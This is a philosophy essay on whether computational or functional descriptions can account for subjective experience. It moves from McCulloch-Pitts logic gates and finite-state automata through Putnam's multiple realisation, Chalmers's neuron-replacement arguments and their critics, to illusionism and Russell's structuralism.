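# Computationalism and participation: whether functional or logical descriptions can account for subjective presence

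## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Computationalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that the mind is a computing system. One branch, computational functionalism, extends this view to consciousness. It holds that any system that carries out the right computation has experiences, whatever it is made of. Many critics object that a computational description gives the structure of an experience but leaves out participation in it. By participation they mean being affected and acting from within, which they argue makes the experience present to someone. The dispute is over whether computational descriptions leave anything out and, if so, what.

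A very small circuit is enough to start with. It controls a limb. A sensor on the limb signals heat, a second line brings an inhibiting signal from elsewhere in the system, and the limb withdraws when there is heat and no inhibiting signal. In Boolean logic, where every variable is either on (1) or off (0), the rule is:

withdraw = heat AND NOT inhibited

| Heat | Inhibited | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|
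| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gate dates from the start of the field. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) treated a neuron's firing as a proposition that is either true or false. They built all their loop-free nets from four elements: a delay, an OR, an AND, and "conjoined negation", which is the rule above with one synaptic delay added. The output neuron fires at time *t* if the heat line fired at *t* − 1 and the inhibiting line did not.

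The table covers every combination of inputs, including any that the system never meets, and an engineer could build a working device from it. But its last column describes only movement. In the bottom row, heat and inhibition are both present and there is no withdrawal. A person carrying a hot dish across a kitchen, determined not to drop it, is in something like that row, and it hurts. Yet the output is 0, the same as in the two rows without heat. Philosophers made this point against behaviourism long ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) recounts their argument that people with enough motive can suppress pain behaviour during excruciating pain, and that a skilled actor can produce the behaviour while feeling nothing.

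There are two complaints about the table. The first is that it leaves out too much, including the dish-carrier's beliefs, desires and everything else between sensor and muscle. A fuller description would fix that. The second is that even if the description included every internal state, someone could still ask why any of it hurts, or why it is there for anyone. Nobody, including functionalists, needs to suppose that this circuit is in pain, so the second complaint becomes interesting only for a system complex enough that it could plausibly be in pain.

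McCulloch and Pitts happen to supply a good illustration, also about heat. Touch a cold object to the skin for a moment and the person feels warmth; hold it there longer and the person feels only cold. To model the illusion, McCulloch and Pitts took a heat receptor N₁, a cold receptor N₂, and two further neurons, N₃ and N₄, whose activity "implies a sensation" of heat and of cold respectively:

N₃(t) = N₁(t − 1) OR [N₂(t − 3) AND NOT N₂(t − 2)]

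N₄(t) = N₂(t − 2) AND N₂(t − 1)

So N₃ fires after real warmth and also after a brief chill. The net explains why these two different stimuli make the same neuron fire. But the claim that a feeling of heat accompanies N₃'s firing is a stipulation, made only by the word "implies", and no step of the construction depends on it.

### Three descriptions of one circuit

In arguments about whether "the function" is enough for a mind, the meaning of the term often shifts between an input-output table, an algorithm with internal states, and the causal organisation of a physical thing. Two systems can be the same in one of these senses and differ in another.

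An input-output table, such as the truth table above, gives the output for each input or history of inputs, but not what happens between input and output.

An algorithm with internal states adds memory. Its simplest formal version is the finite-state automaton, a notion that grew, as Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, points out, from refining and generalising the McCulloch-Pitts formalism. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he wrote in 1993, defines it as a set of input states I₁ … Iₖ, a set of internal states S₁ … Sₘ and a set of output states O₁ … Oₙ, together with a rule for every pairing of an internal state with an input:

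(S, I) → (S′, O′)

Here S′ is the next internal state and O′ the output. Suppose the limb becomes touchy once it has been too hot, so that the inhibiting signal cannot hold it still again until the heat stops. Two internal states will do, Rest and Sore, and each cell below gives the next state and the output:

| State | No heat | Heat, no inhibition | Heat with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Rest, stay | Sore, withdraw | Rest, stay |
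| Sore | Rest, stay | Sore, withdraw | Sore, withdraw |

Heat with inhibition can now produce two different outputs, so a table of present inputs and outputs no longer describes the device. "Sore" is only a label for a state that could equally be called S₂, and it doesn't imply that the automaton feels pain.

Two automata can also have identical input-output tables but work differently inside. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) gives the example of one automaton that outputs zero whatever its input, and another that exhaustively checks whether an input number is prime but outputs zero at every step, including the last, regardless of the result.

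The causal organisation of a physical system consists of which parts affect which others, including what would happen under inputs that never occur. A clockwork arm might jerk back at 3:05 and 3:40 on a day when, by luck, heat reaches it at exactly those moments, with no inhibiting signal. The arm's record for the day fits the truth table, but the heat did not cause the movements. If the heat had come at 3:20, the arm would have stayed where it was. Chalmers similarly argues that a wind-up toy, or perhaps a videotape of his life, could go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system.

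Implementation is the relation that ties an algorithm to a physical system. On Chalmers's account, a system implements an automaton when its physical states, inputs and outputs can be mapped to the formal ones so that, for every rule, being in the matching physical state and receiving the matching input reliably causes the right next state and output. The clockwork arm does not meet this condition at 3:20.

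This brings algorithm and causal organisation close together, but they still differ, because a finite-state automaton's internal state is a single label, while a brain has billions of parts, each in its own state. A thought experiment originating with the philosopher Ned Block shows how much they can differ. In the version in Pelczar's *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, a computer running a gigantic spreadsheet workbook replaces a person's brain. It finds the incoming sensory pattern in the first column of the open sheet, sends the body the motor command in the second column, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. The body keeps all the dispositions it had before, and philosophers call the result Blockhead.

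The workbook is a finite-state automaton whose internal state is the open sheet and whose columns give the input, output and next state. So requiring "internal states" does not rule Blockhead out, even though it has nothing like the interaction among parts that goes on in a brain. Lookup tables of this kind are among the cases that Chalmers finds troubling for finite-state automata, and he turns instead to automata whose internal state is a list of components. A physical system implements one of these only if it has a separate part for each component and the parts depend on one another as the rules require.

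Chalmers calls the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, setting aside what the parts are made of, its "causal topology". "Causal organisation" here means the same thing. A system has such a pattern at many levels of detail, or grains. Chalmers takes the relevant grain to be fine enough to determine how behaviour comes about, which for the brain is probably the level of neurons or something coarser.

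These levels are different from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio's, which readers may know from cognitive science. *Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) summarises Marr and Poggio's levels as the problem a mental capacity is adapted to solve, the procedures and representations that solve it, and the mechanism that implements them. The truth table for the limb, by contrast, doesn't specify a problem or purpose.

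### Consciousness and the theories about it

Chalmers divides mental properties into psychological and phenomenal ones. A psychological property is defined by its causal role. Learning is an example, and on his view so is belief. A phenomenal property is defined by how it feels to have it, or "what it is like," in Thomas Nagel's phrase. Phenomenal consciousness means having phenomenal properties. The pain of a burned hand has both kinds of property, since it makes people guard the hand and it also stings.

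When someone is burned, subjective presence is the fact that the sting is there for that person. It is distinct from any report or behaviour that goes with the sting, and from the sting's particular quality. Two people's burns might feel different, and each would still be present to the person who had it.

Functionalism holds that what makes a mental state the kind of state it is depends on the role it plays, not on what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a deliberately simple theory of pain. On this theory, pain is a state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of the state, and anxiety. It also tends to produce wincing or moaning if no stronger desire conflicts. The person carrying the hot dish has a stronger conflicting desire, so the theory can count her as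 in pain although she does not flinch.

Multiple realisation is the idea that different physical states can play the same role in different creatures. Perhaps the firing of certain nerve fibres plays the pain role in humans. If some silicon state plays it in a Martian, then according to functionalism the Martian is in pain too. Computationalism entails that this is possible. Colombo notes that some critics doubt whether mental kinds are multiply realisable, and that their doubt would also count against computationalism.

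Computationalism concerns mental processes. Its classical form holds that reasoning, perceiving and deciding are literally computations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* warns against conflating computationalism with functionalism, as people often do, because someone can hold that mental processes are computations without holding that mental states are functional states. Hilary Putnam, who brought the computational theory into philosophy in 1967, held both views. He identified mental states with the machine states of an automaton whose rules give probabilities for the next state.

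The rest of the debate concerns the form of the view called computational functionalism. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), which attacks it, describes it as the hypothesis that experience emerges entirely from abstract causal topology, whatever the physical substrate. This is a fair version of the view to criticise. The hypothesis concerns causal organisation, so an objection that only works against input-output tables, like the one from the bottom row of the truth table, does not apply to it.

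Some functionalists require less. Pelczar classifies the positions by what two systems must have in common to be mentally alike. For behaviourists, the same bodily dispositions are enough. Input-output functionalists require the brain's motor surface to depend on its sensory surface in the same way. Pelczar defends a version of this view, on which Blockhead has a mind. Mainstream functionalists, whose view he describes as dominant, also require the right internal wiring, so they would deny that Blockhead has one. Those he calls organicists hold that only a biological organism can have a mind like ours.

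### What critics mean by participation

"Participation" covers at least three different things in this debate. The division below is for ease of explanation and doesn't come from the literature, and the critics mostly use other words.

In one use, participation is a system's causal power over itself. Integrated information theory, the leading example, ties consciousness to a system's own cause-effect structure. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) describes the relevant level as the single grain where that structure is maximal. In the plain withdrawal circuit, signals run only from sensor to limb, and nothing the gate does affects the gate itself. In the version with the Sore state, earlier states at least affect later ones. Participation of this kind is a physical feature, and the idea does not restrict it to biological systems.

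Another use refers to the activity of a living body. Biological and enactive theorists place consciousness in an organism's metabolism and self-maintenance. Enactive theorists also speak of sense-making, in which a living system relates to its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation. Heat, for example, can destroy tissue that an animal must keep in repair to stay alive. Heat can also melt the circuit, but the circuit does not work to maintain itself, so it would not have failed at anything by melting.

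"Participation" can also refer to the subject's part in making any description. Temperature varies continuously, and somebody decided how hot the sensor must get before "heat" counts as 1. In this sense, the subject is the person who drew up the table. The worry is that computation may be observer-relative, meaning that it holds only under an interpretation someone supplies, just as one side of a coin is "heads" only because people call it that. Ma and Kanai grant this for labels but deny it for what the device does once its thresholds are set.

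Something can participate in one of these three senses without participating in another. A silicon network with rich feedback would have causal power over itself but no metabolism. A bacterium keeps itself alive without, as far as anyone knows, describing anything. So an argument that machines lack participation in one sense doesn't settle whether they have it in the other two, and a reply to one critic may not answer another.

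Chalmers's version of the functionalist reply is that most mental properties, including conscious experience, survive any change that preserves a system's causal organisation. He calls this organisational invariance. On this view, a system with the right organisation feels pain as well as showing withdrawal behaviour. Lerchner's version of the presupposition claim is that computation requires an experiencing agent, the mapmaker, to first sort continuous physical states into a finite set of meaningful ones, so computation cannot produce experience.

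## The functionalist case that organisation is enough

### Putnam and the octopus

Putnam's machine-state functionalism had a materialist rival, the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) treated the choice between them as an empirical question, like what temperature is. A person can know that the stove is hot without having heard of molecules, yet temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Likewise, someone can know that she is in pain while knowing nothing about her internal states, and this doesn't show that pain isn't one of them.

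Putnam proposed that pain is a state of a probabilistic automaton. He assumed a physical specification of the sense organs and motor organs, but the automaton's table of rules identifies its internal states only by their place in the table. These states could be chemical or electronic, and he noted that even a body together with a soul could have such a table. On his proposal, an organism that can feel pain has a table of a certain kind, and it is in pain exactly when some of its inputs belong to a special subset. He only sketched this kind of table, which should include something like a set of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors for bodily damage whose signals rank very low in those preferences. He also required that the organism not divide into parts that each have such a table, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single thing that feels pain.

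In his argument from multiple realisation, Putnam says that a brain-state theorist must identify pain with a single physical-chemical state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be in that state when they are in pain, any extraterrestrial capable of pain must share it, and no creature incapable of pain could be in it. The theorist then needs a different state for hunger, another for anger, and so on. If hunger has one chemical basis in a mammal and a different one in an octopus, the theory fails. Putnam conceded that such matches might exist, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately and are almost identical, but he thought it very unlikely that there would be one for every psychological state. Functional similarity is much easier to find. People only call an animal thirsty if it seems to be trying to drink and stops once it has had enough, so any two thirsty animals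 seem to have roughly the same organisation in that respect.

This is a good reason for defining thirst by its role, but a weaker one for thinking that the role brings felt thirst with it, because sorting animals by behaviour inevitably groups those that behave alike. The octopus is also a poor stand-in for a computer because it has neurons, as mammals do. Someone could accept everything Putnam wrote about octopuses and still tie pain to a feature that nervous systems share. Godfrey-Smith (2023) does roughly this in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*. Animal brains differ greatly in architecture, and some have no cortex, but he points to similar large-scale electrical rhythms in many of them, including those of flies. Functionalists therefore need another argument to extend their case from octopuses to silicon.

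### How much organisation, and what kind of link

Functionalists also need to settle which version of functionalism they are defending. Ma and Kanai object that functionalism like Putnam's neglects timing and does not specify the grain at which the relevant causes operate. Input-output functionalists do not see this as a problem, because they consider internal wiring irrelevant.

Functionalists also disagree about how functional roles are linked to mental states. David Lewis and David Armstrong hold that the meaning of "pain" includes pain's tendency to cause certain behaviour, so anyone who understands the word can work out the connection without an experiment. Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism* that Lewis's definitions eliminate mental terms but keep terms for inputs and outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other functionalists use scientific findings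 to fill in the roles. Pelczar identifies beliefs and other cognitive properties with input-output properties, but thinks that conscious experience merely accompanies such properties by natural law.

Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance has the same lawlike form but demands much more organisation. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a grain fine enough to fix its behavioural dispositions, has qualitatively identical experiences. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since a sleeping system would not share the experiences of its waking duplicate.

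Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Chalmers grants that one can coherently imagine a perfect functional copy of a person with no qualia, or with blue qualia where the original has red. He denies that such copies could exist under the actual laws of nature. He points out that one can also imagine a world where relativity doesn't hold, and that this isn't evidence against the theory in our world.

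Chalmers calls this view nonreductive functionalism. A system's organisation determines what it experiences, but an account of that organisation need not explain why there is any experience at all. The view is even compatible with property dualism, on which experience is something beyond the physical process. So Chalmers can agree with the critics that a functional description of pain leaves it logically open whether anyone feels the pain. He still predicts that any real system with the right organisation will feel it.

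Critics used to answer with outlandish cases. Ned Block imagined the population of China organised like a brain, and John Searle imagined the same organisation in water pipes. They thought it obvious that neither system would feel anything. Chalmers replies that it is just as counterintuitive that 10¹¹ neurons should produce experience, yet they do. He considers this a deadlock between intuitions, which he designed his replacement cases to break.

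### Replacing neurons one at a time

Suppose silicon can't support experience, so Robot, a silicon copy of Chalmers with exactly his organisation, has none. Surgeons could turn Chalmers into Robot in small steps, starting by replacing one neuron with a chip. Transducers on the chip take in electrical signals and chemical ions, the chip computes the response the neuron would have given, and the transducers send it out in electrical and chemical form. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. The silicon region grows, with transducers only at its edge, until no neurons remain. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, turn out to matter to the processing, the surgeons replace those too. Each step preserves his organisation, and therefore his behaviour.

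Chalmers imagines that he is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. He supposes that Robot, a silicon system with the same functional organisation, is at the same game but experiences nothing. In a series of cases between him and Robot, each with a few more neurons replaced by silicon chips, the experience would have to disappear either suddenly or gradually.

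If experience disappears all at once, then swapping a single neuron, or a few molecules within one, removes a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers finds this very implausible because no known fundamental law has such a discontinuity. If experience fades gradually, then someone partway through the replacement, whom he calls Joe, has faded experiences. Joe sees tepid pink instead of bright red, and his headache is the mildest twinge. But Joe has Chalmers's organisation, so he exclaims about the vivid uniforms, complains about the noise and, at least if belief is a functional matter, believes what he says. He reasons as well as Chalmers does, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. In every familiar case, conscious beings who are neither distracted nor irrational can judge their own experience fairly accurately. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience has probably not faded,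 and that Robot is conscious too.

Chalmers points out that the argument works differently from the old puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap, although the two look similar. He allows that experience could in principle gradually fade to nothing, as it does when people fall asleep. But a drowsy person's functioning changes along with the experience, whereas Joe's stays the same.

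Searle proposed another case, in which a patient is partway through the replacement of his neurons with chips. He realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. He understands what he is experiencing but can't say it. Chalmers answers that no physical process in the system could be the patient's panic or his new belief, because the remaining neurons do what they did before and the chips do what the replaced neurons did. Searle's case would therefore require beliefs that are independent of everything happening in the head.

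Chalmers accepts that his argument extends to stranger materials. Surgeons could replace the neurons with tiny people who follow instructions, and these people could then take over each other's jobs until a single clerk does them all, recording the state of each component on paper. He holds that if the causal organisation survives, even among marks on paper, the whole system has the original experiences, although the clerk does not. Many readers will take this conclusion as a reason to suspect that one of the premises is false.

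### A switch between two circuits

Joe's case doesn't rule out inverted qualia, because a system whose colour experiences drift from red towards blue can still be right about how vivid and varied they are. To address this, Chalmers adds a switch to the thought experiment.

Suppose that his silicon copy sees blue where he sees red, and that the replacement happens in ten steps, each covering a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable changes to connect them, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. The systems before and after that step differ only in whether one region is neural or silicon. Now suppose that someone with the neural version of the region also has the silicon version installed as a backup circuit, with a switch that determines which of them drives the rest of the brain. If the switch is flipped while he is looking at an apple, his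 experience of the apple changes from red to blue, and it changes back when the switch is flipped again.

He notices nothing, because his organisation is exactly what it would have been without the flip. Chalmers considered this harder to accept than Joe's case, since the change is large, immediate and in front of someone paying full attention. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers has since changed his mind and now considers the fading case stronger.

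Chalmers himself lists some gaps in the switching argument. A copy that runs much faster or slower can't share circuits with a living brain unless someone changes its speed first, so the argument doesn't rule out that a difference in speed alone could invert qualia. It also doesn't rule out inversions caused by differences in the two systems' histories, or shifts that are too slight to notice or occur at the unattended edge of vision. He reasonably finds all of these possibilities arbitrary. He also keeps the switched region small, because someone might say that switching half a brain creates a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare.

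Chalmers also points out that the molecules in a brain change all the time while their functional role stays the same. If experience depended on the material as well as the role, everyone's qualia might already be changing unnoticed. People don't take this possibility seriously because they assume they would notice, but an opponent who accepts that qualia can change unnoticed has given up that assumption. One answer is that molecular turnover inside living tissue may not matter, whereas replacing the tissue may. This distinction isn't arbitrary if being alive has something to do with experience, but the opponent then has to show that it does.

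If anyone ran the switch experiment, Chalmers expects that the subject would report a constant red, and he thinks this would be hard to dispute as evidence. But the report would be no evidence, because the subject's organisation stays the same and he would therefore say the same thing whether or not the colour changed. For the same reason, his conviction afterwards that nothing happened is no evidence either.

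### Could a rational subject be so wrong?

The thought experiments therefore depend on the premise that a rational and attentive subject can't be massively wrong about its own experience. People with Anton syndrome seem to be counterexamples, because brain damage has left them blind but they insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that their belief-forming mechanisms are impaired, while Joe's work perfectly.

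Block disputes that Joe's mechanisms work perfectly. As Mogensen reports the objection, the processes Joe uses to introspect on his experience are misfiring completely, which is naturally read as a malfunction. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by treating functional organisation as the sole measure of health, which assumes the point in dispute. Chalmers's premise is well supported for people with ordinary brains, but all the evidence for it comes from beings made of neurons. Whether it also holds for someone who is half silicon is close to the question at issue.

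The premise that experience can't change unnoticed may also support too much. Suppose that the surgeons replace a tenth of the brain with a chip that contains a giant lookup table of responses to every history of inputs. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, and the person's remarks don't change. One could argue from the premise that the experience has survived, even though the organisation inside that region has gone. Replacing the other nine tenths in the same way would produce something close to Blockhead. Pelczar uses a version of the switch argument to support input-output functionalism. Mainstream functionalists could reply that noticing and judging themselves depend on the wiring that the table replaced. They would then need to say which wiring, and could no longer settle the matter by saying that the person would have noticed.

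In his own reply, Mogensen supposes that a vivid experience of the game just is a certain brain-wide pattern of activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern keeps its shape, but it becomes unclear whether it still counts as a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it bit by bit with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Likewise, it becomes indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he determinately has no other. He never has a faint pink experience that he mistakes for a bright red one. So at no stage is a determinately conscious subject wrong about its experience, and there is no particular neuron whose loss definitely ends the experience.

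This reply faces a problem if the surgeons replace all the visual neurons first, because one would then expect Joe to go on hearing the crowd normally while wrongly insisting that he can see. To avoid that result, Mogensen has to assume that the neural activity behind hearing produces experience only as part of a brain-wide pattern that is itself neural. He describes his assumptions as plausible but controversial.

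Mogensen also needs there to be borderline cases of consciousness, systems in which there is no fact of the matter about whether anyone is having an experience. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find such cases intuitively impossible. Mogensen answers that life developed gradually from single cells to humans, so the alternatives are an incredibly sharp line somewhere in evolution, consciousness in everything, or consciousness in nothing. He has a fallback argument for philosophers who think that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can locate. If someone keeps rewriting a sentence about bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes don't get any paler, and at some point there is no sentence. Vivid experience might likewise stop without first becoming less vivid.

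This means that someone can deny organisational invariance without believing that Joe could exist as Chalmers described him, provided that presence can be indeterminate. It does not make it likely that silicon lacks experience.

### Whether a chip could copy a neuron's role

Other critics object to an earlier step, the chip itself. Lerchner argues that a chip which mimics a neuron's electrical firing preserves only an outsider's map of the neuron and removes the metabolism that experience requires. He says the fading of qualia would be no mystery, because their physical basis has gone. He compares the chip to mechanical hearts, which pump blood but don't release hormones as a living heart does, so patients often have subtle deficits throughout the body.

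This reply has two problems. Releasing hormones is something a heart *does*, so a pump that doesn't release them has failed to copy the heart's role. The example supports describing the role in more detail rather than concluding that role isn't enough. Chalmers's chip also handles chemical signals wherever it meets living tissue, so it isn't limited to electrical firing. More importantly, Lerchner doesn't say what happens when half of Joe's neurons have been replaced and the other half are still alive, with their metabolism intact. Joe either has some experience, has none, or it is indeterminate whether he has any, and the original difficulty returns unless Lerchner adopts something like Mogensen's answer.

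Godfrey-Smith doubts that a perfect functional duplicate could exist in another material, a point he credits largely to the philosopher Rosa Cao. What a neuron does can be described in more or less detail, and two systems are functionally similar only to some degree. If a chip takes a millisecond longer, for example, or two parallel processes are slightly less well synchronised, the functioning has changed. Godfrey-Smith expects such differences to accumulate as chips replace more neurons, in behaviour as well as inside the head. He sees no reason to think that experience would stay the same, and it might change a little at first and then a lot.

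On Godfrey-Smith's account, Chalmers argues that a chip need only closely approximate a neuron. Neurons are noisy, so the same neuron in the same situation gives results that vary within a band. A chip whose results stay within that band does as well as the neuron can reliably do. Godfrey-Smith replies that neurons also change as a result of their own activity, so the rule the chip must follow keeps changing. Comparing single operations misses how these changes build up over time.

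How much follows from this depends on how far the errors build up. A brain whose timing is off by a millisecond is still the brain of someone at a basketball game, and people's neurons surely vary by more than that between a good night's sleep and a bad one. But nobody has shown that the errors would stay small over years of learning. Godfrey-Smith says his point frees people from thinking they have to accept substrate neutrality (the claim that the material doesn't matter), but doesn't show that biological details do matter.

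In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru defend a position they call biological computationalism. They accept that brains compute, but argue that the computation can't be separated from the tissue the way a program can be separated from a laptop. Engineers design a processor's instruction set so that the same binary code can run on different circuits, which lets the algorithm proceed at its own level without reference to the physics underneath. According to Milinkovic and Aru, a brain has no such closed level. Its activity is continuous as well as discrete, it runs at many scales that affect one another, and the need to save energy has shaped it throughout.

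Some of Milinkovic and Aru's evidence concerns neurons that don't fire spikes. These cells respond with smoothly varying voltages called graded potentials. Many spiking neurons can feed into one such cell, which blends their separate pulses into a continuous signal. Research from the 1990s found that graded potentials can carry more information per second than trains of spikes. Milinkovic and Aru add that graded potentials do this with less metabolic energy. In their view, energy limits partly define the computation, as well as affecting its speed.

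This is good evidence against treating the brain as a net of McCulloch and Pitts's on/off units, but it is less damaging to organisational invariance, which doesn't require on/off states. Chalmers's list of components could include non-spiking cells, ion channels and, if necessary, electric fields. Nor does he need a level of description that ignores the ones below it, because he can describe all the parts at the finest grain that affects behaviour. Milinkovic and Aru would say that such a description only encodes the brain's activity across many scales and doesn't have the same structure. But this objection lacks a reason to think that the difference in structure affects experience. Milinkovic himself calls it an open question whether anyone could build a conscious machine on these principles.

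### Adding whatever matters to the role

Functionalists reply to all these critics that if metabolism or timing matters, the description can include it and the copy must match it. Chalmers gives this reply about glial cells. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* argues more generally that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still perform a similar function, so a physical difference doesn't by itself show that biology is necessary.

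Functionalists can reply to an objection by adding detail to their functional description. This reply is hard to fault in any single case, but a functionalist who can always make it may end up with very little to defend. With enough additions, only another living brain would match the description, and then even someone committed to a biological view of consciousness could agree that the same organisation brings the same experience.

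Much depends on how the added property is supposed to matter. Pelczar distinguishes Cao's view, that biology matters because it makes a functional contribution nothing else can make, from Block's view that biology contributes something necessary but not functional.

The functionalist can reply to Cao by including the material's contribution in the functional role. If she is right that no other material can play that role, organisational invariance is still true, but it doesn't apply to any silicon system. Chalmers makes the same point about the suggestion that neurons do something uncomputable, saying that a chip that can't duplicate a neuron's function is irrelevant to the principle. So a law that doesn't mention material can be true even if no other material can play the role, but anyone hoping for conscious computers needs one that can.

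That reply doesn't work against Block. He thinks the brain's constant conversion of electrical signals into chemical ones and back might matter, and a chip could produce the same results without it. A functionalist who added "and the signalling must be electrochemical" to the role would be accepting Block's position. Chalmers avoids this because he describes the organisation only in enough detail to determine behavioural dispositions, and holds that any finer detail is irrelevant to experience. This makes his view substantive. But he justifies stopping at that level with the replacement arguments, so the case again depends on whether a subject like Joe could be wrong about his own experience.

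Godfrey-Smith's proposal shows how close the two sides can get. He conjectures that experience depends on combining point-to-point signals between cells with diffuse, large-scale electrical rhythms. His best evidence is from fruit flies. In one experiment, researchers showed flies a large object and a smaller one, each flickering at a different rate, so that the flicker rate in a fly's brain showed which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers paired the smaller one with activation of a reward circuit, using light, the flies became more likely to attend to it, and their brains' own faster rhythms synchronised with its flicker.

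The flies don't prove the conjecture, because attention isn't the same as presence. Block has also asked Godfrey-Smith why flickering electric lights don't obviously affect people's experience if such rhythms matter so much, and Godfrey-Smith calls it a good question. Even if the conjecture is right, rhythms are a pattern of activity, so a functionalist could add them to the role. Godfrey-Smith agrees that an artificial system with similar rhythms might be conscious, and that it might not have to be alive or made of the same materials as a fly. But he denies that an ordinary computer has these rhythms just because its program models them.

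Substrate neutrality is most defensible as a claim about degree. Pelczar's formulation of mainstream functionalism already has this form, since it includes the claim that similar organisation brings correspondingly similar mental properties. On this version, a slightly slow chip makes for a slightly different experience, and engineers would have to find out whether a given material can come close enough. Block would still reject this claim, as would Seth, who ties consciousness to our nature as living organisms in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. But it no longer supports the inference that, since the material doesn't matter in principle, any computer with the right program will do.

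### If nothing is left over

Other functionalists think that Chalmers conceded too much at the start by treating experience as something that accompanies organisation. Putnam wanted to identify pain with a functional state. He hoped this would remove the question of why that state always comes with pain, just as identifying light with electromagnetic radiation removes the question of why the two occur together.

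Saul Kripke gave the classic objection to identities of this kind. One can identify heat with molecular motion and leave the sensation it causes in people to be explained separately. This is not possible with pain, because the sensation is the very thing to be identified.

Illusionists respond by questioning the appearance itself. Daniel Dennett argued for a view of this sort in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), and Keith Frankish later gave illusionism its name. Illusionists accept that people are in pain and that pain is bad, but deny that pain has a private felt quality beyond what it does. They still have to explain why people are so sure that it has one, and a theory of how brains monitor and report their own states could explain that. On this view, once a theory accounts for everything that a burned person notices, dreads, remembers and says about the sting, including her insistence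 that it is present to her, it has accounted for the sting's presence, so a functional model of the sense of presence would be a model of presence itself.

The usual objection to illusionism is that an illusion is already an experience. A traveller can be wrong that there is water ahead, but something has to be present to him for it to seem that there is water. As Searle put it, where consciousness is concerned the appearance is the reality. Illusionists reply that "seeming" need only mean being disposed to judge and react in certain ways. Critics think this leaves out the seeming they were talking about, and it is hard to see what further argument both sides would accept as neutral.

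Lerchner gives a different answer, based on causal closure, the principle that physical events have physical causes. Saying "I am in pain" moves air, so if the experience causes the report, the experience must have physical power. In a computer, he argues, a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because anything hurts. An illusionist can accept the first step and say that a brain state causes the report without help from any further quality. The point about the gate applies equally to neurons, since many of their ion channels also open when a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner would say that in the living brain the physical process itself constitutes the experience. But a reductive functionalist makes the same kind of identity claim about the functional state, and causal closure doesn't favour one identity over the other.

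Illusionists can't use Chalmers's argument about Joe, because it requires rational beings to be mostly right about their own experience, and illusionists think that even healthy people are deeply wrong about its nature. They don't need the argument either, because Joe makes all the judgements that Chalmers makes, and for an illusionist there is no additional fact about how red the uniforms looked to him.

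## The objection that structure leaves out what has the structure

Illusionists deny that a functional description of pain leaves anything out. Many critics think it must, because of the kind of description it is. Their argument has four steps:

1. A functional description specifies how a state relates to inputs, outputs and other states, and nothing more.
2. Relations need things that stand in them, and those things have some nature of their own.
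3. Experience acquaints people with more than relations. Someone with a burned hand knows how the sting feels, as well as what caused it and what it makes her do.
4. So a functional description of her pain is incomplete.

In the heat-sensitive limb's state table, for example, any state with the right connections would count as Sore.

Even if the argument works, it only shows that a description is incomplete. A map of the London Underground leaves out the tiles on the walls, but a railway that fits the map may still have tiles. Similarly, a chip or brain that implements an automaton has a nature that the automaton's table leaves out. The argument therefore doesn't favour neurons over silicon. It is an argument against the claim that being in pain just is having a state with the right connections, which Chalmers, as a nonreductive functionalist, doesn't hold.

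### From physics to consciousness

The argument comes from a theory about physics. In *The Analysis of Matter*, Russell (1927) argued that people can know the structure of events that nobody perceives. If someone hears two notes at once, two different stimuli must have reached her ear. If notes form a series from low to high, their causes must form a series too. Nobody could read if light didn't preserve the structure of a printed page on its way to the eye. But Russell thought that the intrinsic character of these causes must remain unknown, and that physics never depends on it. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. On this theory, people know the quality as well as the structure only of their own percepts.

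Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, makes a similar argument about consciousness. He claims that physical accounts explain at most structure, meaning arrangement in space and time, and function, meaning causal roles in producing behaviour. We can explain how people tell colours apart or report their pains by finding a mechanism that performs these functions. But even after explaining all such functions, we could still ask why experience accompanies them. He concludes that no physical account can explain consciousness. The same reasoning would apply to computational accounts, since they also explain how a system performs its functions.

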